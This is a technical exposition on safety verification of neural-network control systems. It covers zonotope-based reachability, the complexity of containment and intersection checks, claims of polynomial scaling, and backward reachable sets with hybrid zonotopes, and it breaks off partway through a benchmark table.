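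A polytope given by inequalities is an intersection of halfspaces, so the tool repeats the calculation for each inequality. The unicycle's goal bounds four coordinates above and below, so it requires eight calculations. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that this approach takes polynomial time for any outer polytope given by inequalities.

To check whether a zonotope is disjoint from a polytope { x : Hx ≤ d }, the tool solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. It searches for factors α between -1 and 1 that satisfy H(c + Gα) ≤ d, where c is the zonotope's centre and the columns of G are its generators. Such factors would give a point in both sets, so if none exist, the sets are disjoint.

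Suppose the cart must avoid positions between 3 and 4 at speeds between 0 and 1. The box around the cart's zonotope contains this whole region, so testing only the box would be inconclusive. The linear program has no solution, because position minus speed is at least 2 throughout the region and at most 1.5 in the zonotope.

Checking constrained zonotopes also requires only linear programs. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, intersect the reachable set with the unsafe set, which gives another constrained zonotope. They then find how tightly the size of its factors can be bounded while the set's equations still have a solution. If the smallest such bound is greater than 1, the intersection is empty.

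### When the outer set is a zonotope

Containment can be much harder to check if the outer set is not a list of inequalities. The web page *Polytope Containment* lists the possible cases for polytopes. If the inner polytope is a list of corners and the outer one a list of inequalities, the tool checks each corner against the inequalities. If both have the same form, linear programs are enough. If the inner polytope is a list of inequalities and the outer one a list of corners, the problem is co-NP-complete. This means that every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, but no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

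Kulmburg and Althoff prove in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that checking whether one zonotope contains another is also hard. A single point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one disproves containment, and a linear program can check that point. Proving containment is harder. The obvious methods check every corner of the inner zonotope or every face of the outer one, and a zonotope with only 24 generators in twelve dimensions can have almost five million faces.

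Kulmburg and Althoff give exact algorithms that take polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed. Fixing the dimension helps only when it is small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard logical problems are to solve.

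The paper also links zonotope containment to neural networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no biases and the output f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0). Each max(wᵢ·x, 0) is the support function, in direction x, of the line segment from the origin to wᵢ. The terms with positive aᵢ sum to the support function of a zonotope Z⁺. The terms with negative aᵢ, with their signs flipped, sum to that of a zonotope Z⁻, so f(x) = ρ_Z⁺(x) − ρ_Z⁻(x). The network's output is positive for some input exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. Checking containment can therefore be as hard as deciding whether such a network ever has a positive output.

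The problem arises even when the goal is a box, because some proofs compare one reachable set with another. In the two-neuron example, the linear relaxation encloses the state after one step in [-0.85, 0.85], which lies inside the initial set [-1, 1]. Each further step also starts inside [-1, 1], so the state stays in that range for any number of steps. With more state variables, both sets could be zonotopes with many generators.

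Tools can use a faster test that may miss some cases of containment. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives linear conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. For zonotopes with centres c₁ and c₂ and generator matrices G₁ and G₂, a linear program looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

G₁ = G₂Γ and c₂ − c₁ = G₂β

where the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Any point c₁ + G₁α of the inner zonotope then equals c₂ + G₂(Γα − β), and the new factors Γα − β lie between -1 and 1. If the program finds no solution, the inner zonotope may still be contained, so the tool returns "unknown" for a second reason besides loose propagation.

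*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the degree of containment to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in both the input size and the accuracy. The result also holds for outer zonotopes with fewer than two generators per dimension.

Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff also offer randomized methods in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems* that quickly disprove containment or confirm it with a certain probability. Finding a point of the inner set outside the outer zonotope disproves containment, but probable containment would not be enough for a sound tool.

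### Bounding and splitting polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes follow curved reachable sets closely, but comparing them with other sets is difficult. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* that deciding whether a polynomial zonotope intersects even a single halfspace is NP-hard. The problem remains hard when each term is a product of only two factors.

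The proof uses the problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as few edges as possible connect points in the same group. Huang and colleagues give each point i a factor αᵢ, which is 1 for one group and -1 for the other, and add the term ½αᵢαⱼ for each edge between points i and j. An edge within a group adds ½ to the sum, and an edge between groups subtracts ½, so minimising the sum solves the graph problem. The sum is linear in each factor separately, so even if the factors can take any value from -1 to 1, the sum reaches its minimum where every factor is 1 or -1. With 20 factors, there are more than a million combinations of 1 and -1.

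For three points that are all connected to each other, the minimum is -0.5. Treating the three products as independent gives a quick lower bound of -1.5, which is valid but loose.

The usual algorithm encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope and tests the enclosure instead. If the test fails, the algorithm samples a point from the polynomial zonotope and checks whether it lies in the unsafe set. If the point lies outside, the algorithm splits the range of one factor in half and repeats the procedure for each piece.

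Huang and colleagues test the polynomial zonotope used as an example earlier, (4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0), against the halfspace where the two coordinates add up to at most 0. The sum of the coordinates is

8 + β₁ + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂

Its true minimum is 2, at β₁ = −1, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1, so the set does not intersect the halfspace. If α₁³α₂ is treated as an independent factor, the lower bound is 8 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 4 = −2, and the test cannot show this.

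Splitting α₂ at zero raises the bound to 1 for the piece with positive α₂, so that piece misses the halfspace. The bound for the other piece is still -2. Splitting that piece at α₁ = 0 gives bounds of 1.5 and 1.25, which proves that the whole set misses the halfspace.

In general, a split can increase the error of the enclosure. The error of a single enclosure has no upper limit, so the algorithm may never finish. Huang and colleagues give conditions on the splitting under which the union of the pieces converges to the true set. In one of their experiments, CORA took more than an hour to plot a polynomial zonotope by splitting, and the result was still far from the true boundary. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) reports a similar plot that took about two hours.

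That paper suggests computing the set's support function in many directions instead. This is enough to test the set against halfspaces, but it loses the nonconvex shape that makes polynomial zonotopes useful near obstacles.

### Safe sets with holes and goals made of pieces

These tests work for many non-convex safe sets. An enclosure avoids a group of obstacles exactly when it avoids each one, so a tool can test them separately. The safe set can therefore have any number of holes, as long as each hole is convex or a union of convex sets. For example, checking ten obstacles over 300 time steps requires at most 3,000 linear programs.

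The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the 2026 comparison has a nonconvex safe set. One aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another, so the safe altitudes form two separate ranges. The avoid set is the single range between them, which is convex.

Obstacles may also move. Althoff and colleagues describe methods that predict everything a nearby vehicle could do and use its reachable set as an avoid set that changes with time. They also note that some requirements about the order of events can be reduced to avoidance. To do this, a tool adds a monitor, a small automaton that tracks the system and enters a bad state if the system violates the requirement. The tool then checks whether the monitor can reach that state.

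A goal made of several pieces is harder to test. If the goal is the union of [0, 1] and [1, 2] and the computed enclosure is [0.5, 1.5], the enclosure lies in the goal but in neither interval alone, so testing the intervals separately gives "unknown". The tool could merge the two intervals, or split the enclosure at 1 and test each half.

The same region can be easy or hard to test, depending on how it is described. Suppose an L-shaped corridor consists of two overlapping rectangles, one from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the other from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The line segment from (1.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.3) stays in the corridor, but neither rectangle contains all of it.

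The corridor can also be described as the square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates with its upper right quarter removed. With this description, the tool only has to check the four inequalities of the large square and solve one linear program to show that the segment misses the removed quarter.

In principle, a tool can always convert a goal into obstacles by describing everything outside it. A point is outside a union of polytopes if it violates at least one inequality of each. For a goal made of ten four-dimensional boxes, each with eight inequalities, that gives 8¹⁰ (about a billion) combinations. Many are empty or redundant, but the tool would still have to find the others.

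### Curved limits and the docking benchmark

The distance-dependent speed limit in the spacecraft docking benchmark is a curved constraint. If the spacecraft has position (s₁, s₂) and velocity (v₁, v₂) relative to its target, the limit is

√(v₁² + v₂²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(s₁² + s₂²)

The closer the spacecraft is, the more slowly it must move. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between -0.28 and 0.28.

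Neither the safe set nor the avoid set is convex. A speed of 0.4 is allowed at a distance of 100 on either side of the target, but it is twice the limit at the target itself, halfway between those positions. At a fixed position 100 away, velocities of 0.5 to the left and to the right both exceed the limit, but their midpoint, zero velocity, is allowed. Because the avoid set is not convex, a single linear program cannot test it.

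Some starting states are also very close to the speed limit. At the nearest starting position, (70, 70), the limit is 0.403, and the highest starting speed, with both velocity components at 0.28, is 0.396. A box enclosure that still included this position would fail the test if both velocity ranges had grown by slightly more than 0.005 in each direction.

No tool verified the full benchmark in the 2026 comparison. JuliaReach's proof covers only half the range of each velocity, or a quarter of the initial set by volume. The highest starting speed in that smaller set is 0.198, which is below the speed limit at any distance.

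Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark "remain[s] unsolved one more year" because its specification is curved, the only such specification in the comparison. They describe the plant and controller as relatively simple. The growth of CORA's enclosure suggests a second cause. The enclosure includes clearly unsafe states, so even a better test of the speed limit could not prove safety from it.

### Remedies and their price

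A tool can replace a curved safe set with a polytope inside it. If the enclosure lies inside the polytope, it also lies inside the safe set. For avoid sets, the replacement must contain the original. The tool would be unsound if the polytope extended outside the safe set or the replacement left out part of the avoid set.

For the docking benchmark, the distance is always at least (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and this lower bound is exact at (70, 70). For each position, the allowed velocities form a disc, which the tool can replace with a regular polygon inside it. With k sides, this gives k linear conditions, one for each direction θ at right angles to a side:

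v₁ cos θ + v₂ sin θ ≤ cos(π/k) · (0.2 + 0.002054 (s₁ + s₂)/√2)

The polygon excludes some safe velocities near the middle of each side. A 16-sided polygon with one side facing the direction in which both velocity components are equal and positive allows a speed of only 0.3956 in that direction at (70, 70). That is slightly less than the highest starting speed, so the initial set would fail the test. With 32 sides, the initial set passes, but the tool must check twice as many inequalities.

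Zhang and Xu's *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* covers linear plants with ReLU networks. It represents both the exact reachable set and the unsafe set as hybrid zonotopes, and gives a condition that holds if and only if the two are disjoint. Checking the condition requires solving one mixed-integer program per time step. The program requires both representations to give the same point, and finds the smallest bound on their continuous factors that allows this. If the bound is greater than 1, the sets are disjoint. For this class of system, a failed test shows that the controller is unsafe, because the computed set contains only states the system can reach.

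Such exact descriptions can become very large. In the worst case, the number of binary factors in this method grows exponentially. Replacing some of them with ordinary factors reduces the number but can fill in gaps between the pieces, so the result is again only an enclosure.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses a more compact description that adds one binary factor per neuron. Without simplification, a network with 128 hidden neurons, like the navigation robot's, would still add 3,840 binary factors over 30 control periods. Testing whether the resulting set is empty is NP-complete. Chung and Kousik demonstrate their method on networks with up to 240 neurons.

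Hybrid zonotopes can also help with goals made of several pieces, because there are formulas for the set difference of two hybrid zonotopes. If removing the goal from the reachable set leaves nothing, the goal contains the whole reachable set.

Constrained polynomial zonotopes can represent both curved limits and unions. Kochdumper and Althoff show that computing intersections and unions takes at most polynomial time in the size of the description. The tool must still decide whether the reachable set intersects the avoid set, which means checking whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution with all factors between -1 and 1. This is at least as hard as testing a polynomial zonotope against a halfspace, so it is also NP-hard.

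Splitting the initial set works with any of these tests, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables split. Level-set methods, which describe a region as the set where a function is negative, work for regions of any shape, but the computation they need rises sharply with the state dimension.

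## What the claim of polynomial complexity covers

Researchers often say that set propagation scales polynomially with the state dimension n. Kochdumper and Althoff call this the most important advantage of their polynomial zonotopes, and Sasaki and colleagues say it is why CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for neural networks. For a complete analysis, the claim is that the work of computing an enclosure grows no faster than a fixed power of n if the number of time steps, the accuracy settings and the limit on generators per state variable are all fixed.

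Grid-based methods scale much worse. With 100 points per axis, a grid over the state space has 10,000 points for two state variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. A computer that processed a billion points per second would need about 32 million years to visit every point in the larger grid once. Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually solve a partial differential equation on such a grid, so they need far more computation as the number of state variables grows.

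A zonotope with n state variables and p generators takes n(p + 1) numbers to store. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a maximum order of 50, which allows 600 generators for 12 state variables, so an ordinary zonotope of that size takes 7,212 numbers. With 24 state variables and the same order, it takes 28,824, about four times as many, while the grid grows to 10⁴⁸ points.

The argument for polynomial complexity has four premises:

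1. Every set operation that the tool repeats takes polynomial time in n.
2. Order reduction keeps the number of generators below a fixed multiple of n.
3. The number of time steps does not depend on n.
4. The tool can propagate the whole initial set as a single piece.

If all four are true, the computation takes a fixed number of steps, each requiring a polynomial amount of work. The network adds work that depends mainly on its number of neurons, which is held fixed in the claim.

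### The cost of each operation

The table shows how the amount of computation an operation needs grows with n, according to Althoff and colleagues. The notation O(n²) means that this amount grows at most in proportion to n² when n is large. The linear map uses a matrix with m rows, and the quadratic map computes each new coordinate from products of two old coordinates.

| Representation | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection | Quadratic map |
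|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope, as inequalities | O(n³) for an invertible matrix | O(2ⁿ) | O(1) | not closed |
| Polytope, as corners | O(mn·2ⁿ) | O(n·2²ⁿ) | more than polynomial | not closed |
| Zonotope | O(mn²) | O(n) | not closed | not closed |
| Constrained zonotope | O(mn²) | O(n) | O(n) | not closed |
| Polynomial zonotope | O(mn²) | O(n) | not closed | O(n⁴) |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | O(mn²) | O(n) | O(n) | O(n⁴) |

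These figures apply when the number of generators is proportional to n and the work of joining two lists is not counted. A Minkowski sum of zonotopes therefore takes only n additions, to add the centres. Applying a linear map means multiplying its matrix by the centre and each generator, which takes 86,544 multiplications for twelve state variables and 600 generators. An ordinary computer does this in well under a millisecond.

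How much storage a polytope needs depends on how it is represented. The sum of two twelve-dimensional zonotopes with twelve generators each takes 300 numbers to store as a center and generators. Storing the same set as a list of inequalities could require almost five million inequalities, one for each face.

The quadratic map requires the most computation of any operation in the table. If a polynomial zonotope has 600 factors, squaring it can produce 180,300 different products of two factors. With twelve coordinates for each product, the result contains more than two million numbers before reduction. Doubling the number of state variables and factors roughly quadruples the number of products. This growth is polynomial, but the tool must repeat the calculation at every time step.

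Some operations on polynomial zonotopes do not have polynomial complexity, according to Kochdumper and Althoff's analysis. Their bound for enclosing a polynomial zonotope in a polytope is O(2^(n²)). Their bound for converting a Taylor model is O(n^(4+n) log n) if the model's degree and number of variables grow with n. Their reachability algorithm needs neither operation, so the first premise holds for the steps the algorithm repeats. The premise does not cover the final comparison with the goal and unsafe regions, where even testing a polynomial zonotope against a halfspace is NP-hard.

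Efficient analysis also depends on limiting what the tool can express. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) write that specialised set representations make reachability analysis efficient "at the price of modelling restrictions". They contrast this approach with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts much more general descriptions of a system. The prover's general procedure for real arithmetic cannot handle the high-dimensional sets that realistic controllers require. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use a fast numerical program to search for evidence that one zonotope contains another, and use the prover only to check it.

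### Speed at the expense of precision

The claim depends on order reduction. If a tool squared the set with 600 factors twice without reducing it, the result could contain products of four factors, of which there are about 5.5 billion. Limiting the order cuts the set back to 600 generators after each step. Kochdumper and Althoff use this limit to justify treating the number of generators as a constant times n in all their complexity formulas.

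For linear systems, the total time and memory without reduction grow with the square of the number of steps. Reducing the set at every step makes this growth linear, but brings back the wrapping effect.

The complexity formulas do not include the precision lost by over-approximating sets, which can grow very quickly with the dimension n. The smallest axis-aligned box around a rotated square has at most twice the square's area. In twelve dimensions, some rotations of a cube require a box √12 (about 3.5) times as wide as the cube in every coordinate, with 12⁶ (nearly three million) times its volume. Computing this box takes only a few hundred arithmetic operations.

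Order reduction usually loses much less, because it encloses only the shortest generators in a box. According to Kochdumper and Althoff, these tend to include the generators with high exponents. However, if an order of 50 is precise enough to prove a specification for one plant, it is not guaranteed to be precise enough for a larger one.

### Time steps and polynomial degrees

The number of time steps depends on the deadline and the length of each step, neither of which depends directly on n. But a tool may have to shorten the steps to get a useful enclosure. Kochdumper and Althoff report that step length affects their algorithm more than any other setting. For one two-dimensional oscillator, they normally used 0.005-second steps. To show how closely the enclosure could match the true reachable set, they used 0.0001-second steps, which takes 50 times as many steps for the same period.

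Each step can also take several attempts to find a valid bound on the approximation error. The algorithm needed one to three attempts in the benchmarks, but the complexity results place no limit on the number.

The degree of the polynomials matters even more. For a Taylor model of degree 5, doubling the number of state variables from 12 to 24 raises the maximum number of terms per coordinate from 8,568 to 142,506, about 17 times as many. Doubling the degree to 10 instead raises it to 1,144,066, about 134 times as many. For any fixed degree k, the number of terms is a polynomial in the number of state variables, n, with leading power nᵏ. If a more difficult plant requires a higher degree, the number of terms grows faster with n, so the claim has to specify fixed accuracy settings.

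### Measured growth

Kochdumper and Althoff tested how their method scales on a model of a gene network, which they could enlarge by adding genes. The system is nonlinear and has uncertain inputs. Their algorithm took these times:

| State variables | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 6 | 20 | 54 | 122 |

Quadrupling n made the computation take about 20 times as long, which is slightly worse than n² growth but much better than n³. This supports the claim as stated above, because the settings were the same for every size and the algorithm did not split the set. However, the maximum order was 10 instead of the recommended 50, which makes each step faster. The test involved no neural network, and it measured the time to compute an enclosure rather than to verify a specification.

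Polynomial growth can still require too much computation. According to Althoff and colleagues, the standard methods for linear systems are typically inadequate beyond about 1,000 state variables. At that size, an order of 50 allows 50,000 generators, and applying a full matrix to them takes 50 billion multiplications per step. One remedy is the Krylov method, which uses a much smaller matrix that captures the relevant effect of the original. Another is to divide the plant into subsystems and analyze each one separately, treating the variables of the others as bounded inputs. If each subsystem has a single variable, this amounts to interval arithmetic and has the same dependency loss.

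### When one set is not enough

The weakest premise is that the tool never has to split the initial set to make the enclosure tight enough. Cutting k coordinates into r parts each gives rᵏ pieces. Cutting every coordinate into four therefore gives 16 pieces for two state variables, but 16.8 million for twelve. A tool can leave some coordinates whole, such as those whose starting values are known exactly, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates that need cutting.

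Tools in the 2026 comparison relied on splitting the initial set for several benchmarks. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation task. JuliaReach used 240 for TORA, which has four state variables.

The navigation task needed 640 pieces to cover a square of initial positions 0.2 units wide, with the robot's initial heading and speed known exactly. On average, each piece has the area of a square about 0.008 units wide. If the heading and speed were also uncertain and together had to be split into 640 pieces, the total would be 640 × 640 = 409,600.

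CROWN-Reach processes many pieces in parallel on GPUs and CPUs, which shortens the running time but does not reduce the total work. The adaptive algorithm by Harapanahalli and colleagues reduces the number of pieces by splitting only the boxes that are likely to become too wide. It can reuse the network bounds computed for the original box, so splitting a box does not always require analyzing the network again. In the worst case, it still has to split every box.

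A set representation that needs more computation per operation can need less overall if it makes splitting unnecessary. Kochdumper and Althoff showed this on a model of a vehicle's drivetrain with eleven state variables, where the engine torque had to stay above a limit after 1.5 seconds. They compared ordinary zonotopes, an older type of polynomial zonotope limited to products of two factors, and their own sparse polynomial zonotopes. Ordinary zonotopes need the least computation per operation, but the analysis took 221 seconds because the set had to be split. The older polynomial zonotopes also needed splitting and took 93 seconds. With the sparse polynomial zonotopes, the requirement was verified in 15 seconds without splitting.

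On the oscillator, the computation took 9 seconds with ordinary zonotopes and 17 with sparse polynomial zonotopes, using the same settings. But only the sparse polynomial zonotopes gave an enclosure tight enough, without splitting, to show that the oscillator settles into a stable cycle.

### Why exact answers about ReLU networks are hard

A fast enclosure cannot always lead to a proof, in part because neural network verification is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether any input in a given region produces an output that satisfies given linear conditions, such as those that define an unsafe command. A "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network on that input. But no known algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time for every network, and none exists unless P = NP.

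The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can represent a logical puzzle. Take a formula with true-or-false variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The network then computes two kinds of output:

- For each variable, t = x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
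- For each clause, a value such as c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes every t equal to 0 and every c equal to 1. This network has only one hidden layer, and its size is proportional to the length of the formula. An algorithm that could decide every such question about networks in polynomial time could therefore also decide in polynomial time whether any such formula has a solution. Every other problem in NP could then be solved in polynomial time too.

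Linear relaxations avoid this difficulty and take polynomial time, but they are not exact. Unless P = NP, every sound tool that always finishes in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some networks that satisfy their specification. Splitting the input set or considering neurons' active and inactive states separately can reduce the number of such cases, but it can take exponential time. The same limit applies to closed loops, because even a single control period includes a verification problem for the network. The polynomial bound therefore covers only the time needed to compute an enclosure, which may not be enough to prove the specification.

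### A claim of linear scaling

Siefert and colleagues make a stronger claim for their method, which represents sets as hybrid zonotopes. They say its computational complexity scales linearly with the state dimension and the memory needed for the reachable set grows linearly with time. The method uses functional decomposition to break a function of many variables into functions of one or two. For a pendulum, the difficult parts are the sine and cosine of the angle and the product of the cosine and the angular velocity. The method approximates each part with line segments or flat pieces and adds a bound on the error.

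It combines these parts into one set containing all possible pairs of a current state and the next state. To advance by one step, it intersects this set with the current reachable set and keeps only the next states. With hybrid zonotopes, this mostly means joining matrices, so each step takes O(n) time. In one pendulum example, a step took about 5 milliseconds.

Linear scaling therefore describes the time for one step after the tool has built the set of state pairs. The size of that set depends on how many nonlinear functions the decomposition contains. If each equation of the plant involves only a few of them, their number may grow roughly in proportion to the number of state variables, n. For the general case, Siefert and colleagues use Kolmogorov's theorem that every continuous function on a box can be built from sums and functions of one variable. This gives a bound of 2n³ + n² nonlinear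 functions for n equations in n variables, which is polynomial but not linear. For twelve state variables, the bound is 3,600 functions. With 21 sample points for each function, the set needs 72,000 binary factors, whereas a grid with 21 points per axis would have about 7 × 10¹⁵ points. The theorem does not provide a practical decomposition, although many common functions have an obvious one.

Most of the computation comes later, when the tool has to simplify or examine the sets. Siefert and colleagues tested the method on a version of the single-pendulum benchmark with 50 ReLU neurons. Each step added 75 binary factors, so after three steps the set could contain up to 2²²⁵ convex pieces. To keep the description manageable, the tool enclosed the set in a simpler convex one every three steps. These enclosures took more than 96 per cent of the computing time, while building the initial sets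 and carrying out all the steps took 8 seconds.

For a small initial set, the hybrid zonotope method took 312 seconds for the whole analysis, while CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR each took less than one second. For a larger initial set, with angles from 0 to 1 radian and angular velocities from -0.1 to 0.1, it took about 40 minutes, but it was the only method to analyze the set in one piece without its enclosure growing out of control. Siefert and colleagues could not find settings that allowed the other tools to do the same. NNV, also tested, succeeded after they divided the set into 160 pieces, even though the pendulum has only two state variables.

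## Computing which starting states are safe

Forward propagation tests whether every state in a given initial set is safe. It does not show how much larger a safe set could have been, or which starting states caused a failure. The largest set of safe starting states is often more useful, because a robot could check its state against that set before setting off. A tool can compute this set by working backwards from the avoid set and the goal.

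### Backward reachable sets

The backward reachable set of a target contains the states from which the system can arrive in the target after a given number of steps. With disturbances, one starting state can lead to many later states, so Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish two versions. If next(x, t) is the set of all states that x can lead to after t steps, they are:

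- **The may-set**, { x : next(x, t) contains at least one state of the target }.
- **The must-set**, { x : next(x, t) lies entirely inside the target }.

The two-neuron system's closed loop simplifies to x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with w between -0.1 and 0.1. If the target is [-0.6, 0.6], the one-step must-set is [-1, 1] and the may-set is [-1.4, 1.4]. From x = 1.2, the next state lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so the disturbance determines whether the system lands in the target. Without disturbances, the two sets are the same.

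A starting state is unsafe if even one disturbance could drive the system from it into the avoid set A. The tool therefore needs an outer approximation of the may-set of A, because if the approximation left out part of that set, the tool would label unsafe states as safe. For a goal, the tool needs an inner approximation of the must-set, because the system might miss the goal from any state outside that set. Forward analysis, by contrast, uses a single enclosure to check both the avoid set and the goal.

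An initial set satisfies the reach-avoid specification if it is disjoint from the may-set of A for every number of steps up to the deadline and lies inside the must-set of the goal for at least one. The tool computes the sets for several steps by repeating the one-step calculation, using each result as the next target. It can then test any number of initial sets against them.

### Why networks are hard to run backwards

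Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that, for classical systems without a network, forward and backward analysis differ only by a change of variables. A tool can run the differential equation with time reversed. With a network in the loop, the tool also needs the command, which depends on the state at the start of the control period, the same state the tool has to find.

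The tool also cannot invert the network. A ReLU neuron returns zero for every negative input, so a zero output does not determine the input. The navigation robot's network also turns four state variables into two commands, so many states must produce the same pair of commands.

A single ReLU neuron can send infinitely many starting states to the same next state. In the system x⁺ = x − ReLU(x), every state x ≥ 0 moves to exactly 0 in one step, so the backward reachable set of the point 0 is unbounded. To keep the sets bounded, tools search only within a chosen box of candidate states.

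They also need this box to bound the network, because linear bounds on a network hold only over a known range of inputs. In forward analysis, that range is the current reachable set. In backward analysis, the tool has to start with a guess, and a guess wide enough to be safe makes the bounds loose.

### Linear programs over a box of candidate states

Everett and colleagues included a backward algorithm in their work on linear relaxations. It computes states that are guaranteed to lead to a target, which suits goals. Rober, Everett and How developed outer approximations for avoid sets in 2022, first for linear plants. In outline, their approach is:

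1. Use limits on the possible commands to find a box of states from which some permitted command could bring the plant into the target.
2. Compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network's commands over this box.
3. For each state variable, solve two linear programs to find its smallest and largest values for which some command between the bounds leads into the target.

The result is a smaller box that still contains every part of the may-set that lies in the candidate box. DRIP, a method published in 2023, repeats the calculation with this smaller box as the new candidate box, because the bounds on the network tighten as the box shrinks.

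In the two-neuron example, suppose the candidates lie between -R and R. The linear relaxation gives the command as −0.5x with an error of up to R/4 in either direction, and the computed may-set of [-0.6, 0.6] has radius 1.4 + R/2. Starting from R = 4, successive rounds give radii of 3.4, 3.1 and 2.95. The radius decreases toward 2.8, twice the true radius of 1.4. Splitting the candidate box at zero removes the error because each neuron acts linearly on each half.

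### Exact backward sets with hybrid zonotopes

If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU neurons, a tool can avoid the relaxation. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses the network's graph, the set of all pairs (x, κ(x)) for x in the candidate set. The graph of a single ReLU is two line segments. A hybrid zonotope describes both exactly, with one binary factor that selects between them.

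Connecting the neurons layer by layer gives the graph of the whole network, which is the set of state-command pairs (x, u) with u = κ(x). For the plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the tool keeps only the pairs for which Ax + Bu lies in the target, then drops the command coordinates. The remaining states form the exact one-step backward reachable set. This calculation never inverts the network, because it only selects from pairs in the graph.

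Each backward step adds four ordinary factors, one binary factor and three equations per neuron, plus a few for the candidate set and the plant. The first test system had two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with 15 neurons, plus two more that kept the command between -1 and 1. After five steps, the description had 352 ordinary factors, 85 binary factors and 265 equations.

Computing all five sets took 0.05 seconds, because the method mostly assembles matrices. Checking whether any of the sets intersects the initial set is harder and requires solving one mixed-integer program per step. Solving these programs took 0.64 seconds in total and proved the controller safe. Two linear-programming tools by Rober and colleagues took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to compute their sets, which were so loose that they falsely indicated a possible collision with the unsafe region. The times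 are only roughly comparable, since the methods ran in different programming languages. On a robot model with four state variables, the exact method took about 0.01 seconds to compute the sets and 0.75 seconds to check safety.

With larger networks or more steps, the mixed-integer programs can still become very slow to solve. A follow-up, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, offers two ways to simplify the sets:

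- It merges neurons whose outputs have similar ranges and adds the resulting error to the next layer.
- It replaces the two segments of a ReLU's graph with the triangle around them if the neuron's input range lies mostly on one side of zero.

Both changes can only enlarge the result, so it remains a valid outer approximation. In a test on the four-variable robot with a 100-neuron network, merging reduced the network to between 3 and 13 neurons per step. However, five forward steps took longer with merging (63 seconds) than without it (47 seconds).

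For nonlinear plants, the 2023 paper proposes replacing the plant's equations with piecewise-linear bounds, which hybrid zonotopes can represent. The backward sets are then outer approximations, so they can prove that a system avoids a region but not that it reaches a goal.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which carry internal values from one time step to the next. Each layer's output depends on the layer before it and on its own previous output, and both depend on the starting state. The algorithm uses shared factors to track these dependencies, and builds the set of all pairs of a starting state and a state t steps later. Restricting the starting state gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state gives the backward one.

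A user can limit the number of binary factors. The algorithm then ranks the neurons whose inputs can take both signs by the area of the triangle that encloses each one's graph, and relaxes enough of them to stay within the limit. If it relaxes none, the sets are exact for the model, but the model uses a second recurrent network in place of the plant, so a proof about the real plant would also need a bound on that network's error.

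### Working from both ends with FABRIC

Akinwande and colleagues handle nonlinear plants and disturbances by combining mixed-integer programs with the piecewise-linear plant bounds of OvertPoly. For the may-set, their algorithm DRiPy considers the states in the candidate box from which the system could enter the target, and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among them. These values define the new candidate box, as in DRIP. The algorithm stops after ten rounds or once a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1 per cent. Like OvertPoly, it can encode several steps in one problem.

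The table compares DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier mixed-integer method, on five backward steps from the avoid sets of three benchmarks. TORA and the unicycle have four state variables, and attitude control has six. The computing times and final box volumes are for the medium-sized networks, and smaller volumes are better.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
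|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
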